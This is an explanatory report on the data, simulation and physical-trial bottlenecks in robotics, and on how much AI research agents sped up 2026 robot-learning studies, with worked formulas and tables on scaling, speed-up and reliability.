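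Since Goldberg wrote, the total amount of data has grown quickly, but the kind Goldberg wants, video together with a robot's own motor commands, has grown slowly. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to more than 11 years, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, claims to have collected a similar amount in a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. But handheld grippers don't supply motor commands, and Xiaomi recorded only about 7,200 hours, or ten months, on its own robots.

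### Whether robots need as much data as language models

Goldberg suspects that robots need even more data. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, he describes language as a one-dimensional string made from perhaps 20,000 common words. An object can move and turn in six independent ways, and a hand with fingers can move in about 20. The number of possible motions grows exponentially with the number of independent ways to move.

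However, the number of possible sentences is also enormous. There are about 10^43 ways to string together ten words from a list of 20,000, yet language models write well after training on a tiny fraction of them. We therefore can't use the number of possibilities to work out how many examples a network needs.

Robots may need less data than that. A robot foundation model starts with what its vision-language model has already learned, and much of the 100,000 years of data covers subjects such as law and history that a robot can ignore. A child can handle most household objects after ten years of life, although innate wiring of the kind Zador describes may account for part of that.

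Hours are a poor measure of training data, because a thousand hours of folding the same towel add little to the first ten. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which robots did better in new places when they were trained in more environments and with more objects, while further demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary the amount of data. Xiaomi trained versions of one model on different amounts of handheld recordings, then gave each version the same training on robots. It tested them on four tidying and packing tasks in rooms that were not in the training data.

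| Handheld recordings | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Other experiments found similarly steady gains. *UniWAM* (2026) varied robot data from 250 to 5,000 hours, and *EgoScale* (2026) varied first-person video of people from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. In both, as the data grew, the error in predicting movements fell predictably and success on real robots rose.

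So performance does rise with data, but the table also suggests how expensive this route is. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, a cut of about a fifth with each doubling. If that continued, getting failures down to 1% would take about 15 more doublings:

20,000 hours × 2^15 ≈ 655 million hours ≈ 75,000 years

The result is close to Goldberg's figure only by coincidence. The calculation extrapolates from a few measurements by a factor of more than 30,000 and assumes that developers change only the amount of data, when they would certainly change other things too. Doubling the size of Xiaomi's model raised success from 75% to 79% with no new recordings, and a few hours of practice on a particular job can help far more than thousands of hours of general practice. But the calculation does show that adding more of the same data is a very slow way to make a robot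 reliable.

Precision makes the problem worse. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 control policies in simulation on tasks such as pushing a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance P between peg and hole and the number of demonstrations N. To reach a given success rate, the policies needed

log N = m/(P − c) + n

where m and n are constants and c is the finest clearance the whole system can manage. As P approaches c, the first term grows without limit. By their fitted formula for 50% success, going from a clearance of 10 millimetres to 5 takes about eight times as many demonstrations, and the next millimetre takes another seven times as many. Going from 4 millimetres to 3, which is outside the range they tested, would take roughly 3,000 times as many.

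The limit c depends on the cameras and the demonstrations, however. It was 2.35 millimetres in the standard set-up and 3.85 without the camera on the robot's wrist. It fell to 1.27 when the demonstrations showed a single direct insertion instead of a series of cautious adjustments. A better camera angle or cleaner examples can therefore reduce the error more than almost any amount of extra data would. Xu and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula on real robots.

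These trends call for caution for two further reasons. First, many of them measure errors in predicting recorded movements, not success at a task. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports a close fit for prediction error, but *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error performed significantly worse than the best version. Second, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes, most of these results concern training before a robot goes to work. They don't cover a robot that keeps learning on the job, which is how Binder expects robots to improve after AGI.

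### What each source of data leaves out

Teleoperation produces the recordings most like a robot's own work, but it is slow. *Physical AI* describes the DROID project, in which 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting 76,000 demonstrations. Teleoperated recordings are also affected by the equipment, such as by control delay, and usually lack touch data.

Demonstrations also mostly show the task going well. A robot that makes a small mistake soon ends up in a position that no recording covers, where its next action is likely to be worse. If a task has T steps and the robot errs with probability ε at each, the expected number of steps lost to errors can grow in proportion to T²ε, because an early error can spoil every later step. If the training data also show how to recover from the robot's own mistakes, the loss grows only as uTε, where u is the number of steps needed to recover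 from one mistake. With 100 steps, one error per thousand steps and a five-step recovery, the first expression gives 10 and the second 0.5. To collect such recovery data, some teams let the robot work alone and have a person take over when it goes wrong.

Handheld grippers are cheaper. In one test, three people collected 1,400 demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours. But the recordings don't include the robot's arm, so nobody knows until later whether the arm could have reached the object or moved that fast. The grippers also don't measure force unless they have extra sensors.

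Video of people is the most plentiful source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of the data gap he estimates, but flat images don't show exactly how fingers move in three dimensions. He doesn't expect computer vision to recover that motion in the foreseeable future. Researchers now partly avoid the problem by measuring hand positions while they film. EgoDex, for example, has 829 hours of tabletop tasks recorded with a headset that tracks the wearer's hands.

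*Physical AI* also describes an experiment in which an hour of first-person recording yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, while an hour of teleoperation yielded 135. The researchers had built the robot to resemble a person and used the same sensors on both. An extra hour of human data improved the policy more than an extra hour of robot data. In *UniWAM*, however, adding human video made robots perform worse when there was little data and helped only from about 1,000 hours upwards. Human hands differ from grippers, and the recordings contain neither motor commands nor forces.

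Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Owners of industrial robots save little of their data, partly because the work is repetitive. General-purpose robots would produce more varied data, but nobody has built them yet. He therefore suggests starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the surroundings stay the same.

His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 robot-years of data, or about 520 packages an hour per machine. The machines drop a few packages, and a person helps out. Ambi has used the recordings to improve the sorting and to teach its machines to stack packages, a very different task.

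Goldberg recommends what he calls good old-fashioned engineering to get such robots working well enough to sell. Engineers could use a learned network to choose where to grip a package, ordinary geometry to calculate the joint angles that put the gripper there, and a planning program to find a path that avoids the walls. They can test and replace each part separately, which is hard with a single network that turns images directly into motion. Goldberg thinks such networks need data that only working robots can supply. He told The Robot Report that robot surgeons and butlers were more than ten years away.

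Ambi's 22 years of data are useful evidence that a business can pay for its own data collection, but weaker evidence that the method leads to general-purpose robots, because a sorting machine never records what happens when someone tightens a bolt or pulls a cable through a wall. Collecting data on each new kind of work this way requires another product that customers will buy. Goldberg's method also needs a lot of engineering for each product, though AGI would make engineering cheap.

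Robots could also practise without a customer or an operator. The data would include many of the slips and failures that demonstrations leave out. According to *Physical AI*, the main work is putting the objects back after each attempt and checking whether it succeeded. For some tasks, a few human demonstrations helped more than many hours of this practice.

### How simulation trains a robot

In a simulation, nobody has to reset the objects by hand. To train a four-legged robot, an engineer first describes its body to the computer, including the mass of each limb, the strength of the motors and the friction of the feet. A program called a physics engine then advances the simulation in tiny time steps. At each step, the control policy receives simulated sensor readings and chooses motor commands, and the engine calculates where every part of the body moves next. The policy gains points for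 moving forward and loses them for falling. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely, and the computer can simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once.

The simulated robot never quite matches the real one, so engineers vary the physics between copies. One has a heavier body, another has slippery feet, and a third has motors that respond late. This is domain randomisation. If θ stands for the settings of the network, engineers look for the θ that gives the highest average score

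E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]

where ξ is one set of masses, friction values and delays, J is the score that the policy gets under them, and E_ξ means the average over all the sets. A policy that copes with the whole range should also cope with the real robot, provided the real values fall within that range.

Training in simulation works very well for walking. In an experiment that *Physical AI* cites, Rudin and colleagues (2022) simulated thousands of four-legged robots on one graphics chip. They trained a walking policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for rough ground in about 20, then ran the policies on a real robot. Walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots.

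Handling objects has proved harder. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube, widening the range of simulated physical conditions as the policy improved. In ten trials, the real hand completed 15 face turns six times. With the hardest scrambles, which need 26 turns, it succeeded twice. If every turn was equally likely to fail, the hand got each one right about 94% to 97% of the time. The hand also used sensors inside the cube and a conventional program that chose the turns. Training took months of large-scale computing.

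### Why contact is harder than walking

Walking suits training in simulation because the robot's parts are rigid, its feet touch the ground at only a few points, and the next step can correct a small error. Drone flight suits it too, because a drone in flight touches nothing. Manipulation is less suited to it because a hand has to control an object entirely through contact, where a small error can completely change the outcome.

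Suppose a two-fingered gripper holds a 300-gram glass and each finger presses with force N. Friction holds the glass up only if

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction and mg is the weight of the glass, about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulation, pressing with 3.2 newtons is enough, because friction can then support 3.2 newtons. If the real glass is slightly damp and μ is 0.4, friction can support only 2.6 newtons and the glass slips.

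Randomising the friction would teach the robot to press harder, which is fine for a glass but not for a paper cup. According to *Physical AI*, very wide randomisation ranges produce overcautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in practice.

Shape causes similar problems in simulation. The widely used physics engine MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and lets objects overlap a little to keep the calculations stable. A simulated peg can therefore slide into a tight hole where a real one would jam. Training may even favour movements that succeed only because of such errors and will fail on a real robot.

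The difficulty with simulated data is therefore accuracy rather than quantity. The GR00T N1 paper, which describes a model for humanoid robots, reports generating the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours of computing. At that rate, about 170 such systems running all year would produce Goldberg's 100,000 years of data, but many of the simulated forces would be slightly wrong.

Simulated data work much better when the outcome depends mainly on where things are. A model pretrained only on simulated data (630,000 demonstrations) matched π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that had learned mostly from real robots. Simulated data can also supplement real data. When a robot had to push an object across a surface and real data were scarce, adding simulated data multiplied its success rate by two to seven. The gains levelled off unless the researchers also added more real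 data. Realistic physics in the simulation mattered more than realistic images.

### Simulators that learn from video

Developers can also train a network to predict what a camera will see after each action, without specifying the physics. Such a video world model could in principle simulate wet glass, crumpled cloth and other things that are hard to describe in equations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, though their use in robots is at an early stage.

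These models also make errors. One trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict success whatever the robot does. A 2026 project called PlayWorld therefore trained its model on data from robots playing freely with objects, which included many slips and collisions.

*Physical AI* describes the clearest 2026 result, which comes from a method called VLAW. A real robot attempts some tasks, the world model learns from what happened, and the control policy then practises inside the improved model. This raised success on the real robot by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Most of the gain came from the real attempts. Practice in the world model added 11.6% compared with retraining the policy on only the successful attempts. This suggests that learned simulators can get more out of real data but can't yet replace it.

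World models also seem to improve predictably as they get larger. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted a curve to the prediction errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and the curve closely forecast the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. If that continues, developers could reduce these errors partly by buying more computation. But a model can predict most of a scene accurately and still get the moment of contact wrong, which often decides whether the robot succeeds.

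### What AGI could fix by thinking, and what it would have to measure

AGI could overcome some of these limits without doing any physical work. It could label recordings, remove confusing demonstrations, design better training algorithms and write faster physics engines. It could plan tasks and, for thousands of different machines, do the conventional engineering that Goldberg recommends. It could also build simulated scenes, which AI agents had begun to do by 2026. Some of this would reduce the amount of data robots need, so it may never be necessary to collect the 100,000 years of data.

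Thinking alone can't reveal how slippery a particular gasket is. *Physical AI* gives the example of office robots that keep getting stuck when they open drawers at one site. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the drawer opens easily. They don't discover that the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch until they pull it with a gripper that has a force sensor. They add both to the simulation, measure their strength and retrain the robots.

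An AGI might guess that the drawer had a damper, and it would know what a typical one does, but it would still have to pull the drawer to learn how stiff this one was. That takes seconds. Other quick tests work the same way: reversing a motor shows how fast it responds, a controlled push shows the friction, and lifting a load shows how its weight is distributed. Such measurements could take far less time than recording 100,000 years of demonstrations.

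The slow part of gathering training data would be discovering unexpected mechanisms, such as the dampers in some drawers. A simulator can't include a mechanism that nobody knows is there, and robots would find these only by working in many different places. The millions of robot arms already in factories could record a lot of data once AGI ran them, but most are bolted down and do one kind of job. For more varied data, someone would have to bring them different objects or build robots that could move around.

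Much of the final testing would also require real robots. *Physical AI* describes a statistical method that uses a small number of real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. The method reduced the number of real trials needed to estimate a robot's true success rate with the same confidence by only 20% to 25%. An AGI with a more accurate simulator could probably reduce it further, but it would need real trials to measure the simulator's accuracy.

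## How far AI research labour could speed up robotics

AGI could speed up the robotics research done on computers, such as reading, design, programming and simulation, because it could work faster than people and run in many copies at once. But in a physical trial, a robot takes as long to push a pin into a hole for an AI researcher as for a human one, and someone or something then has to remove the pin before the next trial.

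Binder expects AI engineers to solve the design problems while factories are still building up the robot workforce, which assumes that trials would not delay them for long. Lee's example of a motor that wears out counts against this assumption, because more thinking does not make a motor wear out sooner. How much AI research labour would shorten the design delay depends mostly on how much of the work is physical and whether AI can reduce that physical work.

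### A simple model of the speed-up

Let f be the share of a project's time that goes to physical trials, and let k be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Suppose a team needs 20 months to develop a new gripper, ten for design and programming and ten for trials. If AI does the design and programming 100 times as fast, that part takes about three days, but the trials still take ten months, so the whole project finishes only about twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much a program will gain from extra processors.

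| Share of time on physical trials (f) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If physical trials take up half of a robotics project's time, AI that works a million times as fast as a person would finish the project only slightly sooner than AI that works ten times as fast, but it would finish much sooner if trials take up 1%. This share varies widely between projects. An engineer who trains a walking policy in simulation may need a real robot only at the end, while one testing whether a robot finger survives a year of work spends most of the time waiting for a test bench.

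The formula treats the trials as fixed, but researchers can also make them take less time. If they cut the time by a factor of r, then

speed-up = 1 / (f/r + (1 − f)/k)

In the gripper example, cutting the ten months of trials to two raises the speed-up from 2 to about 9.5. Researchers can save this time by running several robots at once, testing ideas in simulation first, or choosing more informative trials. AI can help with all of these, so extra thinking can partly replace physical trials. The 2026 studies are useful mainly as evidence of how much physical testing it can replace.

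### How fast AI does the programming

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) gives a first idea of k. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, while the other had only the internet. Each team got a four-legged robot for a day and had to make it fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally with nobody steering.

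The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim it had found online, gave up on the easiest method, and was still struggling when the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was faster at some other tasks, including writing the program that steered the robot, but its program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to bring the ball back on its own.

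One incident shows why physical trials often need somebody standing by. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. The model that had helped people in 2025 could not connect to the robot by itself. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task.

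This suggests a k of about 19 compared with beginners who had AI help, or 38 compared with beginners who had none. An experienced roboticist would probably have beaten both teams easily, so k for professional research is likely to be smaller. There were only three trials. The robot was also an off-the-shelf product that could already walk, so Opus 4.7 told it where to go and never had to develop the low-level control policy that moves its legs.

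Opus 4.7 also failed to return the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it controlled the push poorly. People using the controller by hand had learned to nudge the ball home by watching it drift and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the whole task, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could too, given more time and better supporting software. In this test, the model quickly completed the tasks that needed hardly any physical trials but failed the one that needed many. Anthropic had written in 2025 that nobody knew how far physical iteration would be a bottleneck, and the repeat did not settle the question.

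Some projects have no physical trials. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) let Claude run more than 70 simulated experiments on a workstation with four graphics chips to develop a policy that made a four-legged robot follow speed commands on rough ground. The agent read the logs, changed the rewards, started new runs and stopped those that had frozen. The lowest error in following the commanded speed fell from 0.38 in the third of 14 rounds to 0.263 in the twelfth, and the last two rounds brought no improvement. In the best run, about 97% of simulated walks lasted their full length without a fall.

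The agent's most useful discovery was why many early simulator runs had frozen. It traced the problem to ground that contained boxes and stair-like shapes. After it switched to smoother ground, runs began to finish, although some later ones still froze. The change also meant that the robot no longer practised on stairs.

People chose the broad direction, such as which two training methods to tune, and told the agent to consult published code, which supplied four of the rewards it used. Khandelwal and Gupta did not give the same job to human researchers, so we can't calculate k. They also report no test on a physical robot. Their study relied on simulations, which take computer time that the simple model leaves out. An agent that thinks faster still has to wait for simulations unless it has more chips or a quicker simulator.

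### What extra robots add

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the research on real robots. Goldberg, who estimated the 100,000-year data gap, is a co-author. The team built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own AI agent. The agents had to develop control policies for four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into holes four millimetres wide, seating a graphics chip in a narrow socket, and cutting a zip tie with scissors. Each agent tested its ideas on its own robot and shared its code, and the others copied whatever worked.

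Using eight robots instead of one made the research only about two and a half times as fast. The time needed to solve the block task fell from about five hours to about two, and the time for the pin task fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what a larger fleet could achieve. If a share s of the time can't be divided among robots, eight robots give a speed-up of

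1 / (s + (1 − s)/8)

For this to equal 2.5, s must be about 0.31. Even an unlimited number of robots would then speed up the block task only about threefold. Two measurements are too few to trust the exact number, but the other records also show falling returns. As the fleet grew, each robot spent less of its time working because the agents spent more time reading about one another's results. The amount of text they processed grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight.

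Adding robots eventually stops speeding up research when later trials depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs 400 ten-minute trials, run in 20 rounds of 20, and researchers must see the results of each round before planning the next. One robot would take about 67 hours. Twenty robots could run each round's trials at the same time and finish the project in 3 hours 20 minutes. Two hundred robots would take just as long, unless running more trials per round let the researchers skip some rounds.

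The pin task was partly like this. One change, which kept the policy close to movements that had already worked in demonstrations, raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later refinements added around one point each, and the agents could build on the big improvement only after one of them had found it.

A faster AI would still get more out of the same fleet, because the robots often stood idle while their agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model's output. Xiao and colleagues say that access to robots, rather than computing power, limits this kind of research, so reducing idle time would matter.

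Real trials also revealed problems that did not appear in simulation. The team tested three agents, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, and all three solved the block task in simulation by writing ordinary control programs. Two of them failed with the same approach on the real robot, because friction and the block's motion varied between attempts.

ENPIRE's best policies reached a 99% success rate, and the pin policy reached 100% sooner than an earlier training method that relied on human help. These rates allow up to eight retries, so they don't measure precision on the first try. If attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded less than half the time on a single try could reach 99%. The attempts aren't quite independent, because the robot can react to what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this kind of recovery is worth measuring.

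Before the research began, people guided the agents through a one-time set-up for each task. It included limits on where the arms could move, a routine that put the objects back, and a program that recognised success. To make that program, a person recorded a few minutes of good and bad attempts, and the agent wrote code to tell them apart. The grippers limited their own force, so a misaligned pin made the robot stall instead of breaking something. After the set-up, the agents worked without human help. The five hours and the 40 minutes seem to exclude the set-up, which may be most of the work when a team needs only one policy.

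### Using simulation to save trials

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) took almost the opposite approach and allowed only five real-world trials per task. An AI agent first built a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph, using a ready-made model of the robot station and a library of shapes. In the simulation, it invented tasks, looked for ones it couldn't do, and improved a set of programs for seeing and handling objects. Four copies of the agent did this in parallel and occasionally borrowed ideas from one another.

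The real robot then made one attempt. The agent replayed the same program in simulation and corrected the simulator where its results differed from the real ones. It wrote four possible repairs and tried them in simulation before choosing one for the next real attempt. Each physical trial therefore led to many simulated ones, and five physical trials took about ten minutes of robot time.

Afterwards the robot attempted each of three tasks ten times. It put four plates into a box in all ten attempts, folded a towel in half in eight, and scanned and packed two objects in eight. That is 26 successes out of 30, while none of the four other methods produced more than three. One of the four was a version of ENPIRE's method limited to the same five trials, whereas the original had hours of robot time. The comparison therefore shows how well each method uses very few trials, not which would do best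 with more.

The simulator didn't have to be accurate. Simulated contact is unreliable, and the towel simulation was especially crude, but Hu and colleagues argue that the agent carried over methods and known limits rather than exact movements, and used the real trials to correct the rest. In a larger comparison between two simulators, with one standing in for reality, the full method succeeded in 85% of the scanning attempts. The success rate fell to 58% without simulated testing of repairs, and to 24% without the open-ended practice beforehand.

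*SimEX* also allows a rough estimate of f. On the scanning tasks, each copy of the agent spent about 5.4 hours thinking during the simulation stage and 31 minutes during the real trials. With ten minutes of robot time, that gives

f = 10 / (324 + 31 + 10) ≈ 0.03

If the thinking became 100 times as fast, the total would fall from about six hours to under 14 minutes, a speed-up of about 27 times. But the programs from the simulation stage can be reused for other tasks. A second task of the same kind would need only the 31 minutes of thinking and the ten minutes on the robot, so f would be about 0.24 and the speed-up only about four times. As AI gets better at reusing what it knows, physical trials take up a larger share of the remaining time.

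Both figures leave out the time the simulations took to run and the work of the person who put the objects back between trials and watched over the robot. Hu and colleagues used only one type of robot, and each task lasted a couple of minutes, so a failed attempt wasted little time.

### Choosing what to practise

Trials save time only if the conclusions drawn from them are correct. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more carefully than the other studies. The researchers gave seven AI models a total of 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, using over four years of agent running time. Any agent will look better if it tries often enough and keeps its best result, so they compared one long session with the best of three short ones that used the same total time. A separate program also judged the finished policies on starting positions the agents had never seen.

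For four of the five models tested, one long session scored between 14.5 and 31.9 percentage points higher than several short sessions started afresh, averaged over the five groups of simulated tasks. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually found its first solution within a short session and gained only 2.9 points. So the agents learned from their failures, but when a task was easy for them, several fresh starts worked about as well.

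The agents could also save useful programs and notes for later tasks, and learn from what other agents had saved. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no saved material, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with material saved by Claude Opus 5. This supports the case for fast progress after AGI, because one AI could use robot time to learn something and all the others could then use what it learned.

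Mistakes spread in the same way. In one simulated run, an agent wrote a program, based on only sixteen attempts, to check whether it had put an object in the right place. The program later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Since the agent stopped trying whenever the program reported success, most of the later practice was useless. The run's final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two otherwise identical runs.

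On the physical robot, agents practised each task for up to 12 hours and had to learn to reset the scene themselves. A person then set up ten new scenes for each task and confirmed the results. Three models wrote programs that ran without further changes. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 70.2%, GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% and Opus 5's 35.6%.

The agents had done better in practice than in the tests because they had made practice too easy. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of those policies succeeded in all ten new scenes. In the block-pushing task, six of the ten test scenes required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, but only ten of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts did, because its own resets rarely produced such a start. The agents also turned single accidents into permanent rules. Fable 5.1 decided that the arm could reach no further than 49 centimetres with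 its gripper upright, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 56. In about three quarters of the tests that failed or only partly succeeded, the policy had stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen.

Better judgement would avoid many of these errors without extra trials, so a smarter researcher could make much better use of robot time. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% when it watched the scene and chose each command as it went instead of writing a program in advance. But these live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 minutes for the written programs, largely because the robot had to wait for the model. Each of these scores comes from a single practice run, and the live scores cover only five scenes per task.

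A test with a more dexterous machine shows that learning by trial and error can be fast when each trial is short. Fable 5.1 took over a robot hand with 22 joints and within two and a half hours had learned to type digits on a number pad at more than five keys per second. It typed the first 100 digits of pi three times with one error in total. It did all of this on the real hand, which Wang and colleagues later found hard to simulate accurately. At five presses a second, a robot can make thousands of attempts in an hour. But practice wears out hardware. In the tests with the two-armed robot, the agents wore through the pads on its grippers.

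### Designing new robots

In the studies so far, AI agents controlled robots that already existed. Trials of new hands, sensors and joints take longer because somebody has to make the part first. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to design whole machines from a stock of toy-style bricks, gears and motors, sometimes with one kind of 3D-printed part. Each machine had to cross an obstacle such as a wall, a gap or a rope. The ten obstacles each had three levels of difficulty, and an agent could test up to 30 designs per obstacle in simulation, or 60 if it needed the printed part.

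The agents solved 98% of the easy obstacles in simulation, 70% of the medium ones and 48% of the hard ones. Two automatic search methods solved none with the same number of tests. A single language model design, without testing or revision, rarely worked either. Testing therefore mattered, even though the strongest agent's first idea was often the one that eventually succeeded.

The first simulator, which used published data about the parts, was badly wrong. People built 15 of the robots that had crossed an obstacle in simulation, and none crossed the real one in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, gears came apart and long frames sagged. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 then asked for measurements of the parts and compared videos of the real runs with the simulation. One kind of pin, for example, resisted turning less than a fifth as strongly as assumed. After the agent corrected the simulator,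 66% of the new designs that worked in simulation also worked in reality.

Nehme and colleagues then showed the agents videos of their robots' failures on the easy and medium obstacles and let them redesign the robots. Failures fell from 18 to 5, and the success rate at those levels rose from 73% to 93%. Each redesigned robot faced the same obstacle that the original had failed on, so the gain measures how well an agent can fix a known fault, not how well its next design will work the first time.

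Most of the human time went into building. People assembled, tested and repaired 135 robots in an estimated 240 hours, or about an hour and three quarters per robot. They also judged the results from the videos. Over the same period the agents simulated 12,774 different designs. Building and testing them at the same rate would have taken about 22,700 hours, more than eleven years of full-time work for one person. Simulation therefore saved a lot of physical work, but only after it had been corrected using results from real tests.

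The agents could have saved more assembly time, but nobody had asked them to make the robots easy to build. Their typical successful robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the design with the fewest pieces for the same obstacle. At the measured pace of 43 seconds per piece, the typical robot takes about 80 minutes to assemble, and the smaller one would take about half an hour.

Combining abilities was also difficult. When an agent had to design one robot for all ten easy obstacles, the best robot cleared six on the real courses. These robots had no sensors and followed a fixed sequence of motor commands, so the study is weak evidence of how fast AI could develop a good hand. A hand has to be strong, sensitive to touch, small and durable, and people can't assemble a new one in 80 minutes.

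### Why these results don't settle the case of AGI

As of 2026, AI agents can do most of the programming and analysis in small robotics projects, and a rough simulator can reduce the robot time for a simple task to minutes. This is reasonable evidence that such projects are already getting faster, but weak evidence of how much faster, because nobody has timed expert human teams on the same projects from start to finish. The people timed in Project Fetch were beginners. *ENPIRE* includes a comparison with an older training method, but it covers only one task and doesn't count the preparation.

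The studies probably understate how much physical work is involved in harder problems. Most trials lasted seconds or minutes, and mistakes did little harm. A durability test of a robot finger can take weeks, and running many tests at once doesn't shorten any of them. If engineers need the results before they can design the next version, physical work could easily make up more than half of the project. Safety tests on large walking robots would be slower still if people had to stand by each time.

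In other ways, the studies underestimate what AGI could do. Stronger models already achieved better results with the same few trials. With the *SimEX* method, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised success on the simulated scanning tasks from 67% to 82%. An AGI might notice that its practice was too easy, or ask for the measurement that would decide between two designs. It could also take over some of the work people did in these studies. If it could operate a robot about as well as a remote human operator, it could put plates back on a table between trials and perhaps assemble simple prototypes. This would let robots run day and night in far greater numbers than human assistants could manage, though each trial would take just as long. Companies might also spend much more on test equipment if they expected useful robots soon.

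The speedup depends heavily on how much of the research time goes to physical trials and how much faster AGI could get through them. Suppose that good robot hands would take another 20 years of research at today's pace, and that AGI did everything except the trials 100 times as fast. The hands would take about ten years if trials made up half of the current research time, but just over two if trials made up a tenth. Getting through the trials five times as fast would also cut the ten years to about two. AI agents in 2026 have exceeded that fivefold speedup on tasks with plates and towels, where a failed attempt wastes two minutes, but none has yet tried to develop a durable hand.

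## Reliability and transfer to new settings in working robots

To replace a worker, a robot needs reliability, meaning that it seldom fails, and transfer, meaning that it succeeds with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. It has to do the job thousands of times, including under bad lighting, with worn grippers and after a supplier changes the packaging. Faster research could produce a robot that does the job well in the laboratory but does not meet this standard. A convincing video is not evidence of reliability, because a company can make one with a robot that succeeds once in ten tries.

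### How small errors add up

Most jobs consist of many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and a failure at any step ruins the job, it completes a job of n steps with probability

P = pⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), even though someone watching any one movement would think it was very good. At 99.9% per step, it would finish a 50-step job 95% of the time. To finish the 20-step job 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, which means making one-hundredth as many errors as at 95%.

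The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the robot can't correct them, but neither assumption is quite true. A robot that misjudges shiny pans will misjudge most of them, so its failures will cluster in certain jobs. Correction makes a bigger difference. If the robot noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, its success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99.5%, and it would finish the 20-step job 90% of the time.

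### Which jobs robots already do

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded how well robots performed 14 tasks without human control, using a five-grade scale. For each task, they considered the best robot of any shape and its success rate, speed, cost and ability to transfer to new settings. They relied on published evidence and interviews with roboticists, and did not test the robots themselves.

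| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled places | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
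| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Moving a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial robots are good enough and safe enough to be worth paying for | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating under water |

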